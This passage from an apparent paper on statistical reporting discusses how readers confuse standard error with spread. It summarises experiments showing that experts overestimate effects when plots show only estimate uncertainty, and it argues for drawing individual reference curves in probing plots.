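This confusion is common in other fields. Habibzadeh (2025) notes in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* that biomedical papers often report the standard error as a measure of spread, and *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that readers may mistake it for one.

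*An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomized experiments in which medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty saw the same findings in different forms. Despite their expertise, these readers could overestimate treatment effects considerably when a plot showed only the uncertainty of the estimate. They judged the effects more accurately when the plot also showed how much individual outcomes varied. The experiments did not involve probing plots, but they support drawing the individual reference curves as well as the interval.
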